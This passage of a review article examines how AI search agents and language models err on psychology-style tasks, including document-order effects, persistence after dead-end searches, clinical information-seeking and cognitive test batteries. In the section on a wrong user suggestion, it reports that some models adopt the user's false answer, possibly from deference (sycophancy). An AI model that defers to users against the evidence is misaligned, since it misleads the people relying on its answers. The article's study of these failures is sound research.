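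Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models give the wrong name more often, by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66.0 (MiniMax M2.5). For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, so many responses were empty that the true effect could lie anywhere between −8.5 and +28.5 points. When Xiao and Yu instead put all the relevant documents in the prompt, so that the models didn't have to search, the order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next (7.5 points).

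They suggest that order matters more when an agent has to search. But the two tasks also differ in how many documents the model sees. The collection holds three documents for the right name and two for the wrong one, so a model that sees all five can go with the majority. An agent that searches once and opens both conflicting documents has used up its three actions and has one document for each name. It may then rely on the order because it has no other basis for choosing, or it may decline to choose, as GLM-5 did in 89% of its trials.

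The log shows how the errors arose when the wrong document came first. Claude Opus 5 opened the document with the right name in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong name in those. In the other 142 trials, it gave the wrong name 43% of the time. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them.

These percentages come from a rough measure. A response counts as adopting the wrong name if it contains that name anywhere and a judge marked the response incorrect, even if the agent chose somebody else. In a check of 155 responses, many of them picked because they looked doubtful, Xiao and Yu found 20 such false positives. Removing these lowered the order effect for Opus 5 from 26.0 to 23.0 points.

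### A history of useless work

People often keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, the sunk cost. To test agents for something similar, Xiao and Yu gave them an invented log of ten earlier searches that led nowhere. In one task, the agent must identify the organization founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. To find it, the agent has to look into the delegation the curator came from, but the searches in the log are about the organizing committee. Xiao and Yu then recorded whether the agent ever switched to the productive route, which they defined as making at least one search that returned mostly documents on that route.

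An agent might fail to switch merely because ten earlier searches clutter its prompt. The matched control is therefore a neutral history with the same number of searches and results and nearly the same length, made up of searches for unrelated documents. If p₀, p_N and p_D are the switching rates with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

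Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The total fall is 76.5 points:

100 − 23.5 = (100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5) = 13 + 63.5

Having a long history at all accounts for 13 points of the fall, and what the history contains accounts for the other 63.5. Without the neutral condition, one might have attributed the whole fall to the dead end or to the length of the prompt.

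Qwen3-Next is an extreme case. The other eight models in this comparison always switched when they had no history or the neutral history. The dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven of them and not at all in MiniMax. The smallest reduction, 3.6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, comes from just seven of 197 worlds, but all seven changed in the same direction, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁷).

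It is doubtful that this is a sunk-cost effect. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of such escalation in language models, traces the idea to research on people who were responsible for a losing investment. When Xiao and Yu described identical work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, they detected no difference in switching for any model. Qwen3-Next's estimate was in the opposite direction from a sunk-cost effect, with 8 points less switching when the work was described as a previous assistant's. The agents may instead have continued the pattern in the prompt, as Gemma continued its own wrong answers in the n-back task. The prompt also included an instruction to continue "from where you left off", which one could reasonably read as a request to stay on the same track.

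In another test, the search tool steered the agents' first five searches towards the dead end, so the agents did the useless work themselves. Most of Qwen3-Next's runs ended before a sixth search, but it switched away from the dead end in 24 of the 25 that got that far. These runs are a small and selected group, but in them Qwen3-Next showed no sign of the stubbornness that the invented log produced.

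### A wrong suggestion from the user

For confirmation bias, the researchers added a suggestion to the question, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The suggested answer was wrong. Each world had three documents for it and three against it, and the control was the same question without a suggestion. The table shows how far each rate fell when the prompt included the wrong suggestion:

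| Model | Accuracy (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence (points) | Opened counter-evidence (points) | Gave the suggested answer after opening counter-evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% of 41 trials |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% of 66 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% of 51 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% of 135 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% of 146 |
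| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% of 148 |

Three other Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss of accuracy, and Fable 5 again returned too many empty responses to be included.

Given the wrong suggestion, Luna mostly stopped finding counter-evidence, retrieving some in 20.5% of worlds compared with 76% without the suggestion. When it did retrieve any, it nearly always opened some, in both conditions. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved counter-evidence but often left it unopened. MiniMax opened it in two thirds of worlds and then gave the suggested answer in 45% of those. Without a suggestion, it made the same error in 23% of the trials where it opened counter-evidence, so the suggestion explains only part of the 45%.

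The share of Luna's queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, which suggests a simple mechanism. The search tool matches words, so a query with that name returns documents that mention it. Luna may have been searching for support for the suggestion, or it may have searched for the name to check it and received one-sided results.

The label "confirmation bias" is also questionable because the hypothesis comes from the user. An agent that adopts it may be deferring to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the only detectable change in accuracy was an increase for GLM-5. This comparison can't establish which explanation is right, since there is little reason to expect a model to favor its own guess about who wrote a book that does not exist.

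### Two instructions that might help

If an agent neglects contrary evidence, telling it to look for some is an obvious remedy. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six models, always together with the wrong suggestion. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, and the other to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The changes, in percentage points, were:

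| Model | Search against: opened counter-evidence | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
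| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

When told to search against their hypotheses, Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next read more counter-evidence, and their accuracy rose by about as much as their reading did. MiniMax also read more counter-evidence but became less accurate, which would have looked like an improvement if only reading had been measured. The experiment does not explain the drop, but it fits the earlier finding that MiniMax often makes mistakes after reading the right document.

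GLM-5 gained more than the 21.2 points it had lost to the wrong suggestion, with almost no change in reading. The instruction to search against a hypothesis may therefore improve GLM-5's answers in general. Testing the instruction on questions without a suggestion would show whether it does.

### Models that test their own guesses

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) study hypotheses that the model itself generates. They adapted a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason, who also devised the card task. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People who first guess "even numbers going up by two" and test 8, 10, 12 get a "yes" and learn very little. Testing 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", but that would refute their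 guess.

The process measure is the number of tests that contradict the current guess divided by the number that agree with it. Among Wason's 29 participants, the average ratio was 1.79 for those whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others. Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models 80 games each, with various rules and up to 45 turns. Every model had a ratio below 1, meaning it mostly chose tests that agreed with its guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

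But Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits a guess can still refute it if the guess is too broad. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", the triple 1, 3, 5 fits the guess and gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad, so the ratio measures bias well only to the extent that this is true.

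Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts developed for people. One has the model propose a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect. The other has it look for two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, instead of one rule and its exceptions. They report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these figures cover only the six models that reason before answering. In the table of results, the other five average 19% without help, 25% with the opposites prompt and 13% with the two-rule prompt.

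Reasoning improved success without making the tests less one-sided. Qwen3-8B found the rule in 21% of games with its reasoning mode on, compared with 6% with it off, while its ratio fell from 0.35 to 0.15. One-sided testing is therefore only one of the factors limiting these models. Training can reduce it. After training on tests it had proposed under the opposites prompt, Qwen3-8B also corrected its own mistakes more often in competition mathematics, solving 60% of one set of problems when given five retries, compared with 33% before. A larger version of the model showed no significant gain.

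### The same stages in larger collections

The documents in the invented worlds have a median length of 17 or 18 words, and the nine-word snippets often include the name in the document. An agent may therefore have seen the relevant evidence in a document it never opened. Web documents are longer and unlabelled, which makes both the search and the diagnosis harder.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) studied six agents using 830 questions and a collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, people had marked the documents that were sufficient to answer it. Liu and Zhu call an error a retrieval gap if none of the documents marked for that question appeared in the agent's search results, and a utilization gap if at least one did. Agents that searched more were not more accurate. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made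 a median of 33 searches per question and answered 38.0% correctly, while the most accurate, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 and answered 74.1% correctly. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a sufficient document, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

Kimi K2.6 and Deepseek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate (69.2% and 68.6%), but most of Kimi's errors were utilization gaps and most of Deepseek's were retrieval gaps. Liu and Zhu conclude that agents with nearly the same score can need opposite repairs. The evidence that these two do is thin, because retrieval gaps made up 48% of Kimi's errors and possibly as little as 52% of Deepseek's. The split also depends on how one treats runs that ended without an answer, since leaving them out lowers Kimi's share of retrieval gaps to 24%.

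A utilization gap includes both documents the agent never opened and documents it read but misused. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, separate the two and find that the main problem depends on the document collection. On a version of the same 830 questions, agents failed to retrieve a relevant page in 43% to 47% of cases. On two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, they opened a relevant page but still answered wrongly in 48% to 60% of cases. Wang and colleagues required answers to match the reference wording exactly, so some of the answers marked wrong may be correct.

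One early mistake can cause several later ones. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) therefore assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error could no longer be repaired. By this rule, about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, happened while the agent was still looking for a promising direction. An agent that spends most of its steps searching will probably make most of its mistakes while searching, so counts of errors per stage also need a denominator. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) provides one by labelling the stage of every part of the log, whether or not it contains an error.

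### Tests that a medical agent does not order

An agent can also fail by not asking for available information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first consultation to the detailed laboratory results. The models had to request findings one at a time before proposing a diagnosis and treatment.

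The models requested about 57% of the available findings in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which included the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that requested more findings scored higher overall (R = 0.69). The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation across models supports this only weakly, because a model with more medical knowledge may also be better at choosing what to request. Giving the models the findings they did not request would test the claim directly.

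Early mistakes often persisted. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round, which Braitsch and colleagues see as anchoring. By their counts, 151 of 307 correct diagnoses (49.2%) stayed correct, so wrong diagnoses persisted about a third more often than correct ones, not at nearly twice the rate, as they write. The standard for a correct diagnosis also rose from round to round. In one case, models correctly updated their diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia but lost marks for not naming the exact subtype.

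The models' written reasoning revealed less than their requests did. A language model checked 1,008 reasoning traces for biases and other reasoning errors. It found them in only 8.8% of the traces and rated 91% as high quality. In a trace, a model can argue sensibly from the findings it has without mentioning a test it should have ordered.

### Process measures and test scores

Records of behaviour can also reveal differences between systems that perform equally well. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each task they recorded a score and several process measures, such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win. They then trained a classifier to tell people from agents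 and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent, which is 0.5 for guessing.

On the 13 tasks where people and agents had similar scores, the process measures had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for the scores. The AUC for scores was almost certain to be low, because the researchers selected these tasks for their similar scores. The other 17 tasks offer a fairer comparison, and on those the process measures had a smaller advantage (0.87 versus 0.80). Some of that advantage may come from using several process measures but only one score per task. The agents also worked from screenshots, so some differences between people and agents may reflect the interface rather than how the models solve problems.

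Process measures become less useful once developers train models to match them. Rmus and colleagues trained open models to imitate people's process measures on three of the tasks. The classifier then labeled 66% of the models' runs as human. That share fell to 39% when the classifier used measures that were not used in training, and to 20% when the models worked on a different task.

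## Comparing error profiles with human data

Rmus and colleagues used records of human behaviour to tell people from agents. Researchers can also use such records to see how a model's errors differ from people's. Psychologists have published results for each condition of many experiments, so researchers can test a model under the same conditions and compare its error rates with the human ones.

The simplest comparison tests whether a model shows a *human effect*, a difference in performance between test conditions that is reliably found in people. Suppose people's error rates are 2% on easy items and 10% on hard items. A model with error rates of 40% and 48% shows the effect in the right direction and at the right size (8 percentage points), but it fails on easy items twenty times as often as people do.

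A match in direction is weak evidence. A system whose errors had nothing to do with the two conditions would still match about half the time, and if one condition is harder, almost any system will do worse on it, whatever its method. A model is much less likely to accidentally match people's error rate in every condition or give the same wrong answers as people.

### False alarms and the wrong word

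Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large scale in *CogBattery*. They gave text versions of 13 psychological experiments to 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The experiments cover working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning, and judging one's own answers. They took the human results for each experiment from the study that supplied the task, and most of these results include a separate record for each participant.

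One experiment was the n-back task, which Hu and Lewis also used. In the 2-back version, a letter is a match if it repeats the one two positions earlier. Some non-matching letters are lures, meaning they appeared recently but in the wrong position. People wrongly answer "match" to lures more often than to other non-matching letters.

The models showed this effect too, but they also answered "match" to 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people. Of the 54 models, 39 had a higher rate than people. Sixteen models gave nearly the same answer every time, but leaving them out reduced the gap only from 25.7 to 23.8 percentage points. The models also barely distinguished true matches from lures, answering "match" only 4.8 points more often to true matches, compared with 36.7 points for people.

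Several mistakes could produce this pattern. A model might answer "match" whenever the letter appears anywhere in the visible sequence, or it might misunderstand the task, as Hu and Lewis found with some models. Counting false alarms separately for letters that had and had not appeared before would test the first possibility.

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word in coloured ink, such as RED in blue, and name the colour of the ink. A text prompt has no ink, so Hou and colleagues gave the colour as a written label. People and models were both less accurate when the word and the colour conflicted:

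| | Word and colour agree, correct | Word and colour conflict, correct | Conflict, answered with the word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |

On conflicting trials, the most common error for both people and models was reporting the word itself, which accounted for about 56% of people's errors and 84% of the models'. But the models made this error nine times as often as people did. The difference may partly come from how the test was adapted for models, because ink and print are different kinds of information for a person, whereas the prompt contains two colour words and an instruction about which one to report.

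### Stated confidence and wagers

Two of the experiments tested whether models can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first, models answered two-option general-knowledge questions in French and stated their confidence. They were less accurate than people (65.9% against 72.2%) but more confident (85.9% against 79.3%).

A model can be overconfident on average and still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Hou and colleagues therefore also measured how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, using the AUROC (which Rmus and colleagues call AUC). People scored 0.714 and the models 0.573, where 0.5 is chance.

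The models' token probabilities, the probabilities they assigned to the two options before answering, were more informative than their stated confidence. The AUROC was 0.763 in the 41 models for which Hou and colleagues could read enough of these probabilities, against 0.569 for stated confidence on the same questions. They chose the cutoff for inclusion after seeing the data, but the AUROC was still 0.705 with 48 models, close to the human figure. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be right, and most of it was missing from the stated confidence.

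In the second experiment, the models learned to classify strings of letters that followed an invented grammar, and bet one or two sweets on each answer. People's bets give an indirect measure of their confidence, but 37 of the 54 models placed the same bet every time, so their bets didn't measure confidence. Twenty-nine of them always bet low, including Gemma 3 27B, which classified 86.7% of the strings correctly.

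A control experiment suggests that, in many models, the original experiment measured a preference for a label rather than an extreme lack of insight. Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and ran the task again on 51 models, with A as the low bet in one version and the high bet in the other. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Only seven mostly switched letters to stay with the same amount. It is less clear that this preference explains most of the constant bets, since only 21 of the 36 constant bettors in the second run were among the 30 that stuck to a letter.

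### Do the differences disappear in better models?

The average over 54 models includes some that can hardly do the tasks. To find out whether these models caused the differences, Hou and colleagues set a minimum standard, or gate, for each experiment. In the n-back task, for example, a model passed if it answered "match" reliably more often to true matches than to other letters. Among the 32 models that passed, the excess of false alarms was 26.6 points, slightly higher than in the full panel. Of the 24 models that classified the strings better than chance, 15 still placed constant bets.

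The gates are easy to pass, though. Of the 32 models that passed in the n-back task, 19 had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy on matches and non-matches) below 60%. In the Stroop task, a model had to do better than chance when word and colour agreed, so it could pass by reading the word every time, an error that the gate might have been expected to exclude.

A look at the nine largest models, with at least 27 billion parameters each, gives a more mixed picture:

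| Measure | People | All models | Gap, all models | Gap, nine largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-back, false alarms on ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% | +25.7 | +35.1 |
| Stroop, extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | +32.0 | +4.3 |
| Pressing a key when told to withhold | 21.4% | 25.4% | +4.0 | −21.4 |
| False-belief stories, accuracy | 98.3% | 77.2% | −21.0 | −7.8 |
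| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.714 | 0.573 | −0.141 | −0.026 |

The gaps in the Stroop task and in stated confidence nearly closed, but the n-back gap remained. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only nine models, and the true n-back gap for models of this size could be anywhere from 10 to 64 points. Some large models also became less like people by doing better. None of the nine pressed the key when it should have held back, while people made this mistake on about one trial in five.

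Hou and colleagues also measured each model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation away, and larger models were not consistently closer. This measure makes models look more humanlike on tasks where people differ a lot, so it is a poor basis for ranking the tasks.

### Testing the names of the abilities

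Results like these invite statements such as "the model has weak working memory." That would mean more than a poor n-back score if models that do badly on one working-memory task also tend to do badly on others. Hou and colleagues tested whether the five groups of experiments have this kind of predictive value:

1. They left out one family of models.
2. From the remaining families, they learned to predict a model's score on each task from its general level on the other 12.
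3. They added its scores on the other tasks in the same group, such as the other working-memory tasks.
4. They checked whether the addition improved the predictions for the family they had left out.

The addition reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, so it may have made no difference. Hou and colleagues tried all 600,600 ways to divide 13 tasks into groups of these sizes, and about 14.6% of them predicted the scores at least as well as the psychological grouping.

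The test would probably have detected groups about as strong as those in a sample of 345 people. In 97 of 100 simulations with groups of that strength, no more than 5% of the random groupings matched the true one. However, a direct comparison with those 345 people was inconclusive, and other tasks might group differently.

A model's general level matters much more. A single dimension accounted for 39% of the variation in the models' scores and correlated strongly with their size (r = 0.80). A low digit-span score is therefore some reason to expect low scores in general, but little additional reason to expect trouble with the n-back task. The correlation between these two working-memory tasks was 0.08 across the models, compared with 0.32 in people.

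### What changes when a human test becomes a prompt

Many human tests are hard because people forget and have to hurry. A text prompt removes both difficulties. In one of the 13 experiments, people heard a list of 16 words several times and recalled as many as they could after each reading. They recalled 7.2 words after the first reading and about 1.5 more after each further one. The models produced 13.5 words the first time and did not improve. Because the list stayed in their prompt throughout, their curve does not measure learning.

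An adapted test can still expose an error that memory limits do not explain. When asked which words had been on the list, the models wrongly accepted 28.1% of the new words, compared with 4.3% for people, although the list was still in the models' input. The models repeated nine digits correctly more often than people did (75.0% against 32.7%), as expected when repeating only requires copying. But they reversed three digits correctly only 61.1% of the time, even with the digits in their input, compared with 96.1% for people working from memory.

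Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, measured how much a visible history helps people. Eleven people searched for tokens hidden in boxes, first without a record of their moves and then with one. Their average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981 out of 1, and on a card-sorting task it rose from 0.782 to 0.838. Comparing a model that can see its history with people who cannot see theirs therefore gives the model an advantage, at least on tasks like these.

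No people took the text versions of the tests in "CogBattery", so the gaps it reports between models and people include any effect of converting the tests to text, along with any real difference. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and recorded only one response at each step. They also chose the main measure for each task after seeing initial results, which may have favoured measures with large gaps. The published test materials may have been in the models' training data.

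### Finishing, scoring well and behaving like people

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, showed that models can score well while behaving unusually. It tested 35 models on seven decision-making experiments and measured both how they chose and how much they won. In one experiment, a player sees some payouts from two options and then chooses between them one or six more times. People tend to try the option they know less about when more choices remain. Nearly all of the seven best-known models earned more than people did but explored little in this way.

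In another experiment, a player pumps up a balloon to earn money and loses everything if it bursts. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version earned the same score by making opposite mistakes. One never took a risk, and the other always risked everything. These models are all old, and Coda-Forno and colleagues set them to give their most probable answer every time, which removes one possible source of exploration. Neither limitation affects the case for recording choices as well as winnings.

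Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, went back to something closer to the original experiments. Their agents work through ten tasks in a web browser, with the same kinds of pictures and buttons that people see in online studies. The scoring has three levels:

- Level 1 is completion. Five checks cover matters such as whether the agent reached the end and answered at least 80% of the trials.
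- Level 2 is accuracy relative to people. An agent that matches the average person scores 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation better scores 0.84.
- Level 3 covers human effects, for example whether the agent is more accurate when moving dots are easier to follow. An effect scores 1 if it is statistically significant in the human direction, 0.5 if it is in that direction but not significant, and 0 otherwise.

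An agent that stops early may leave too few trials to test an effect. Fernandez and colleagues exclude that effect from the average, because scoring it 0 would treat missing data as proof that the effect is absent. For example, if an agent scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on three of a task's four equally important effects and the fourth is untestable, its Level 3 score is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Counting the fourth effect as a failure would lower the score to 0.375.

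If no effect can be tested, the session receives a 0 at Level 3, because otherwise an agent could improve its ranking by abandoning the tasks it does badly. Fernandez and colleagues therefore report two averages, one over all sessions and one over "measurable" sessions, in which the tests cover at least half of the task's effects by weight. The two averages differ greatly for Qwen3-VL, which abandoned many tasks. Its overall score was 26.4 out of 100 across all sessions, the lowest of the four models in the study, but 48.3 across its 41 measurable sessions, which put it third.

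Leaving out untestable effects can also hide errors. An effect can be untestable because an agent gives the same response throughout, as with the constant bets in "CogBattery", and that may be an important error in itself. The counts of untestable effects, which Fernandez and colleagues also report, are therefore part of the result.

The four inexpensive models each attempted every task ten times. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed all the completion checks, and the others usually failed because the agent declared the task finished too soon. An agent that pressed random keys completed every session, so completion is weak evidence of ability. In the measurable sessions, the average Level 3 score was 0.490, compared with 0.184 for random key presses. Even in sessions that passed every completion check, only 40% of the testable effects were significant and in the same direction as in humans.

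The average combines very uneven results. All agents preferred to save more people in moral dilemmas wherever this could be tested. People stay longer at a source of rewards when the next one is harder to reach, but no agent did so in the 32 testable sessions. No agent responded faster when moving dots were easier to follow, probably because the software showed the models still images.

Level 3 checks only the direction of an effect, so it cannot reveal the kind of difference that Hou and colleagues found in the n-back task. Level 2 uses human averages and spreads, but only for measures on which higher values are better. No people have completed these versions of the tasks. Fernandez and colleagues consider this the study's most important limitation, but think it affects the comparison of directions least.

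### Plurals of invented words

Most of these experiments have the subject choose from a short list of responses, but the Wug Test, which psychologists devised to study children's grammar, requires a new word. A child who learns that a picture shows a "wug" and then calls two of them "wugs" must be applying a rule, because the child has never heard the plural.

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave a written test of forming plurals to six models and 160 people, 40 for each of four languages. Every item had the same form as this one: a sottle appeared in the garden yesterday, another came today, and now there are two of what? They made the 30 invented words in each language by changing the first consonant of real words.

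Excluding BERT, an older model that failed almost every item, the models and people did not differ reliably in overall accuracy. But people did worst in English (84.8%), where the models did significantly better, while the models did worst in Catalan. Some people misread the question and answered "yes" instead of giving a plural, so part of their error rate reflects how clear the instructions were.

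People and models gave some of the same answers. Both wrote "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", on the pattern of "fungi", and both often missed spelling changes in Catalan, writing "fronjes" instead of "fronges". Pantelidou and colleagues report that only people turned the invented words back into real ones ("fomputer" into "computer") or inserted irrelevant words such as "more". But their table of examples lists "tree", "child" and "rain" among the models' answers, along with "més", the Catalan word for "more". These answers probably came from BERT, because it was trained to fill gaps in text with likely words. If so, the claim holds only for the other five models.

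The article describes the kinds of error but gives their frequencies only in the accompanying data files. It therefore shows that models and people share some errors, but not that they make them equally often. The title's claim about what makes a language hard for models is also less secure than it sounds, because it rests on results from four languages, with the models doing best in Spanish rather than in English, the largest.

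### Tests made for patients

Neuropsychologists use standard tests to find out which abilities a brain injury or disease has affected. They know how healthy people score, and they interpret particular errors as signs of particular problems. Several research groups have given these tests to AI systems.

In the clock drawing test, a patient draws a clock face with all its numbers and sets the hands to a given time. In *Evidence of Cognitive Deficits and Developmental Advances in Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, McGiffin and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models for a clock showing ten past nine. Image generators drew it directly, and language models wrote code to draw it. Most models produced something recognisable as a clock, but seven left out numbers, and only GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5 set both hands correctly. Some pictures contained additions such as human hands.

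Galatzer-Levy and colleagues relate errors in the models' clock drawings to similar errors by patients, but warn against comparing the models directly with patients. In a patient, missing numbers can indicate a problem with attention or working memory. Additions can indicate a failure to suppress irrelevant responses, which doctors often see in frontal lobe disorders. But an image generator that draws human hands on a clock may only have confused two meanings of "hands".

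They also showed five models a clock at 5:45. Because only Claude 3.5 Sonnet read it correctly, they conclude that the drawing errors came from a failure to understand or use the numbers. Their own results contradict this, since the two models that drew the right time, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5, both read the clock as 9:00. Drawing a time correctly is good evidence that a person can read a clock, but the same inference fails for these models.

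The study also provides little basis for any error profile, because each model drew only one clock. Its scoring description requires the short hand to point to 11, which would be wrong for ten past nine.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, used far more evidence. They gave 51 vision tests, with 1,586 pictures in total, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For 27 of the tests they collected new human data online. They applied the usual clinical criterion, which counts a score as impaired if

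(score − average of healthy people) / standard deviation of healthy people < −2

If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of healthy people fall below this cutoff on any one test, so a healthy person would fail about one test in 50. GPT-4o and Claude each failed 18 of the 50 tests to which the cutoff applied, and Gemini failed 16.

The models matched or outperformed people at naming objects, even from outlines or silhouettes. They did badly at tasks that people find trivial, such as comparing the lengths of lines, matching unfamiliar shapes, or naming letters that overlap. The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses, with correlations above 0.79 across the tests.

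In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), Storrs says this pattern is extremely rare in people. A person with such trouble perceiving shapes would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, but most people with that condition also struggle to recognise objects. She suggests the models' training data contain many pictures with named objects but few captions describing the exact length and position of lines.

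Some features of the tests may have increased the contrast. Most of the object tests required naming, while many of the simpler ones required comparing pictures, so the models' difficulty might be partly with making comparisons. Some tests had only five items, so a single mistake lowers the score by 20 points. On tests that nearly all healthy people pass, the standard deviation is small, so a small difference in accuracy can count as an impairment.

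Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In their box-searching task, a token moves to a new box each time the player finds it. Their score multiplies the share of tokens found by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors. A player who finds 6 of 8 tokens and makes 6 avoidable errors in 30 guesses scores 6/8 × (1 − 6/30) = 0.6.

The best models did as well as people or better when given text descriptions, but several fell almost to zero on the harder version when given only pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the difficulty for people is remembering where they have looked, while for models it is using information they already have. Their strongest evidence is that GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no new facts about the boxes.

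A simpler explanation, that GPT-5 misread the picture, fits that result at least as well. The text would have corrected the misreading, and GPT-5's near-perfect score afterwards suggests that it can use the information. Haznitrama and colleagues distinguish failures of basic reading from failures of the ability under test. They count opening the same empty box twice as a failure of the ability, but a model that misreads the picture would make that mistake too.

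### Can a model have a deficit?

The best argument for using the word "deficit" is that a deficit profile shows which tasks need checking before anyone relies on a system. A robot that names objects perfectly but cannot compare two lengths will fail at some jobs, whatever the reason for the weakness, and an average over all 51 vision tests would hide that weakness. The tests also come with human norms. Most of the pictures in the vision study could not have been in the training data, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for the models' successes.

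A clinician can infer more than a low score from a poorly drawn clock, because many studies have linked such drawings to other problems and to disease in people, who all have the same kind of brain. No such studies link an AI system's clock drawing to anything else the system does. The failure of the psychological groupings in "CogBattery" suggests that a model's result on one test of an ability may be a poor predictor of its results on other tests of the same ability.

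Differences from people can also be improvements, so Fernandez and colleagues divide human effects into capacities, which are needed to perform well, and biases, which are not. Staying longer at a source of rewards when another is hard to reach is a capacity, because it earns more. Retaliating after an opponent's betrayal is a bias in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, because resuming cooperation at once earns the most. In the measurable sessions, agents showed 66% of the testable biases but only 31% of the testable capacities. An overall score for human likeness would therefore have mostly reflected their biases.

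"Deficit" is therefore reasonable as shorthand for a low score on a capacity that matters for some use. To claim that a model has a weak underlying ability, a researcher would also have to show that the score predicts failures on other tasks that need the ability. Haznitrama and colleagues tried this with each of their three tests:

| Test | Ability | Other task | Correlation | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
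| Completing a pattern of figures | Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles | 0.87 | 6 |
| Searching boxes | Updating spatial information | Questions about a long text | 0.43 (not significant) | 10 |
| Sorting cards by a changing rule | Flexibility | Switching between tasks | 0.24 (not significant) | 10 |

Only the first test passed, and both tasks it links are visual puzzles about abstract patterns. With only ten models, the other two correlations are too uncertain to show that those tests failed.

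## Measuring whether systems err on the same items

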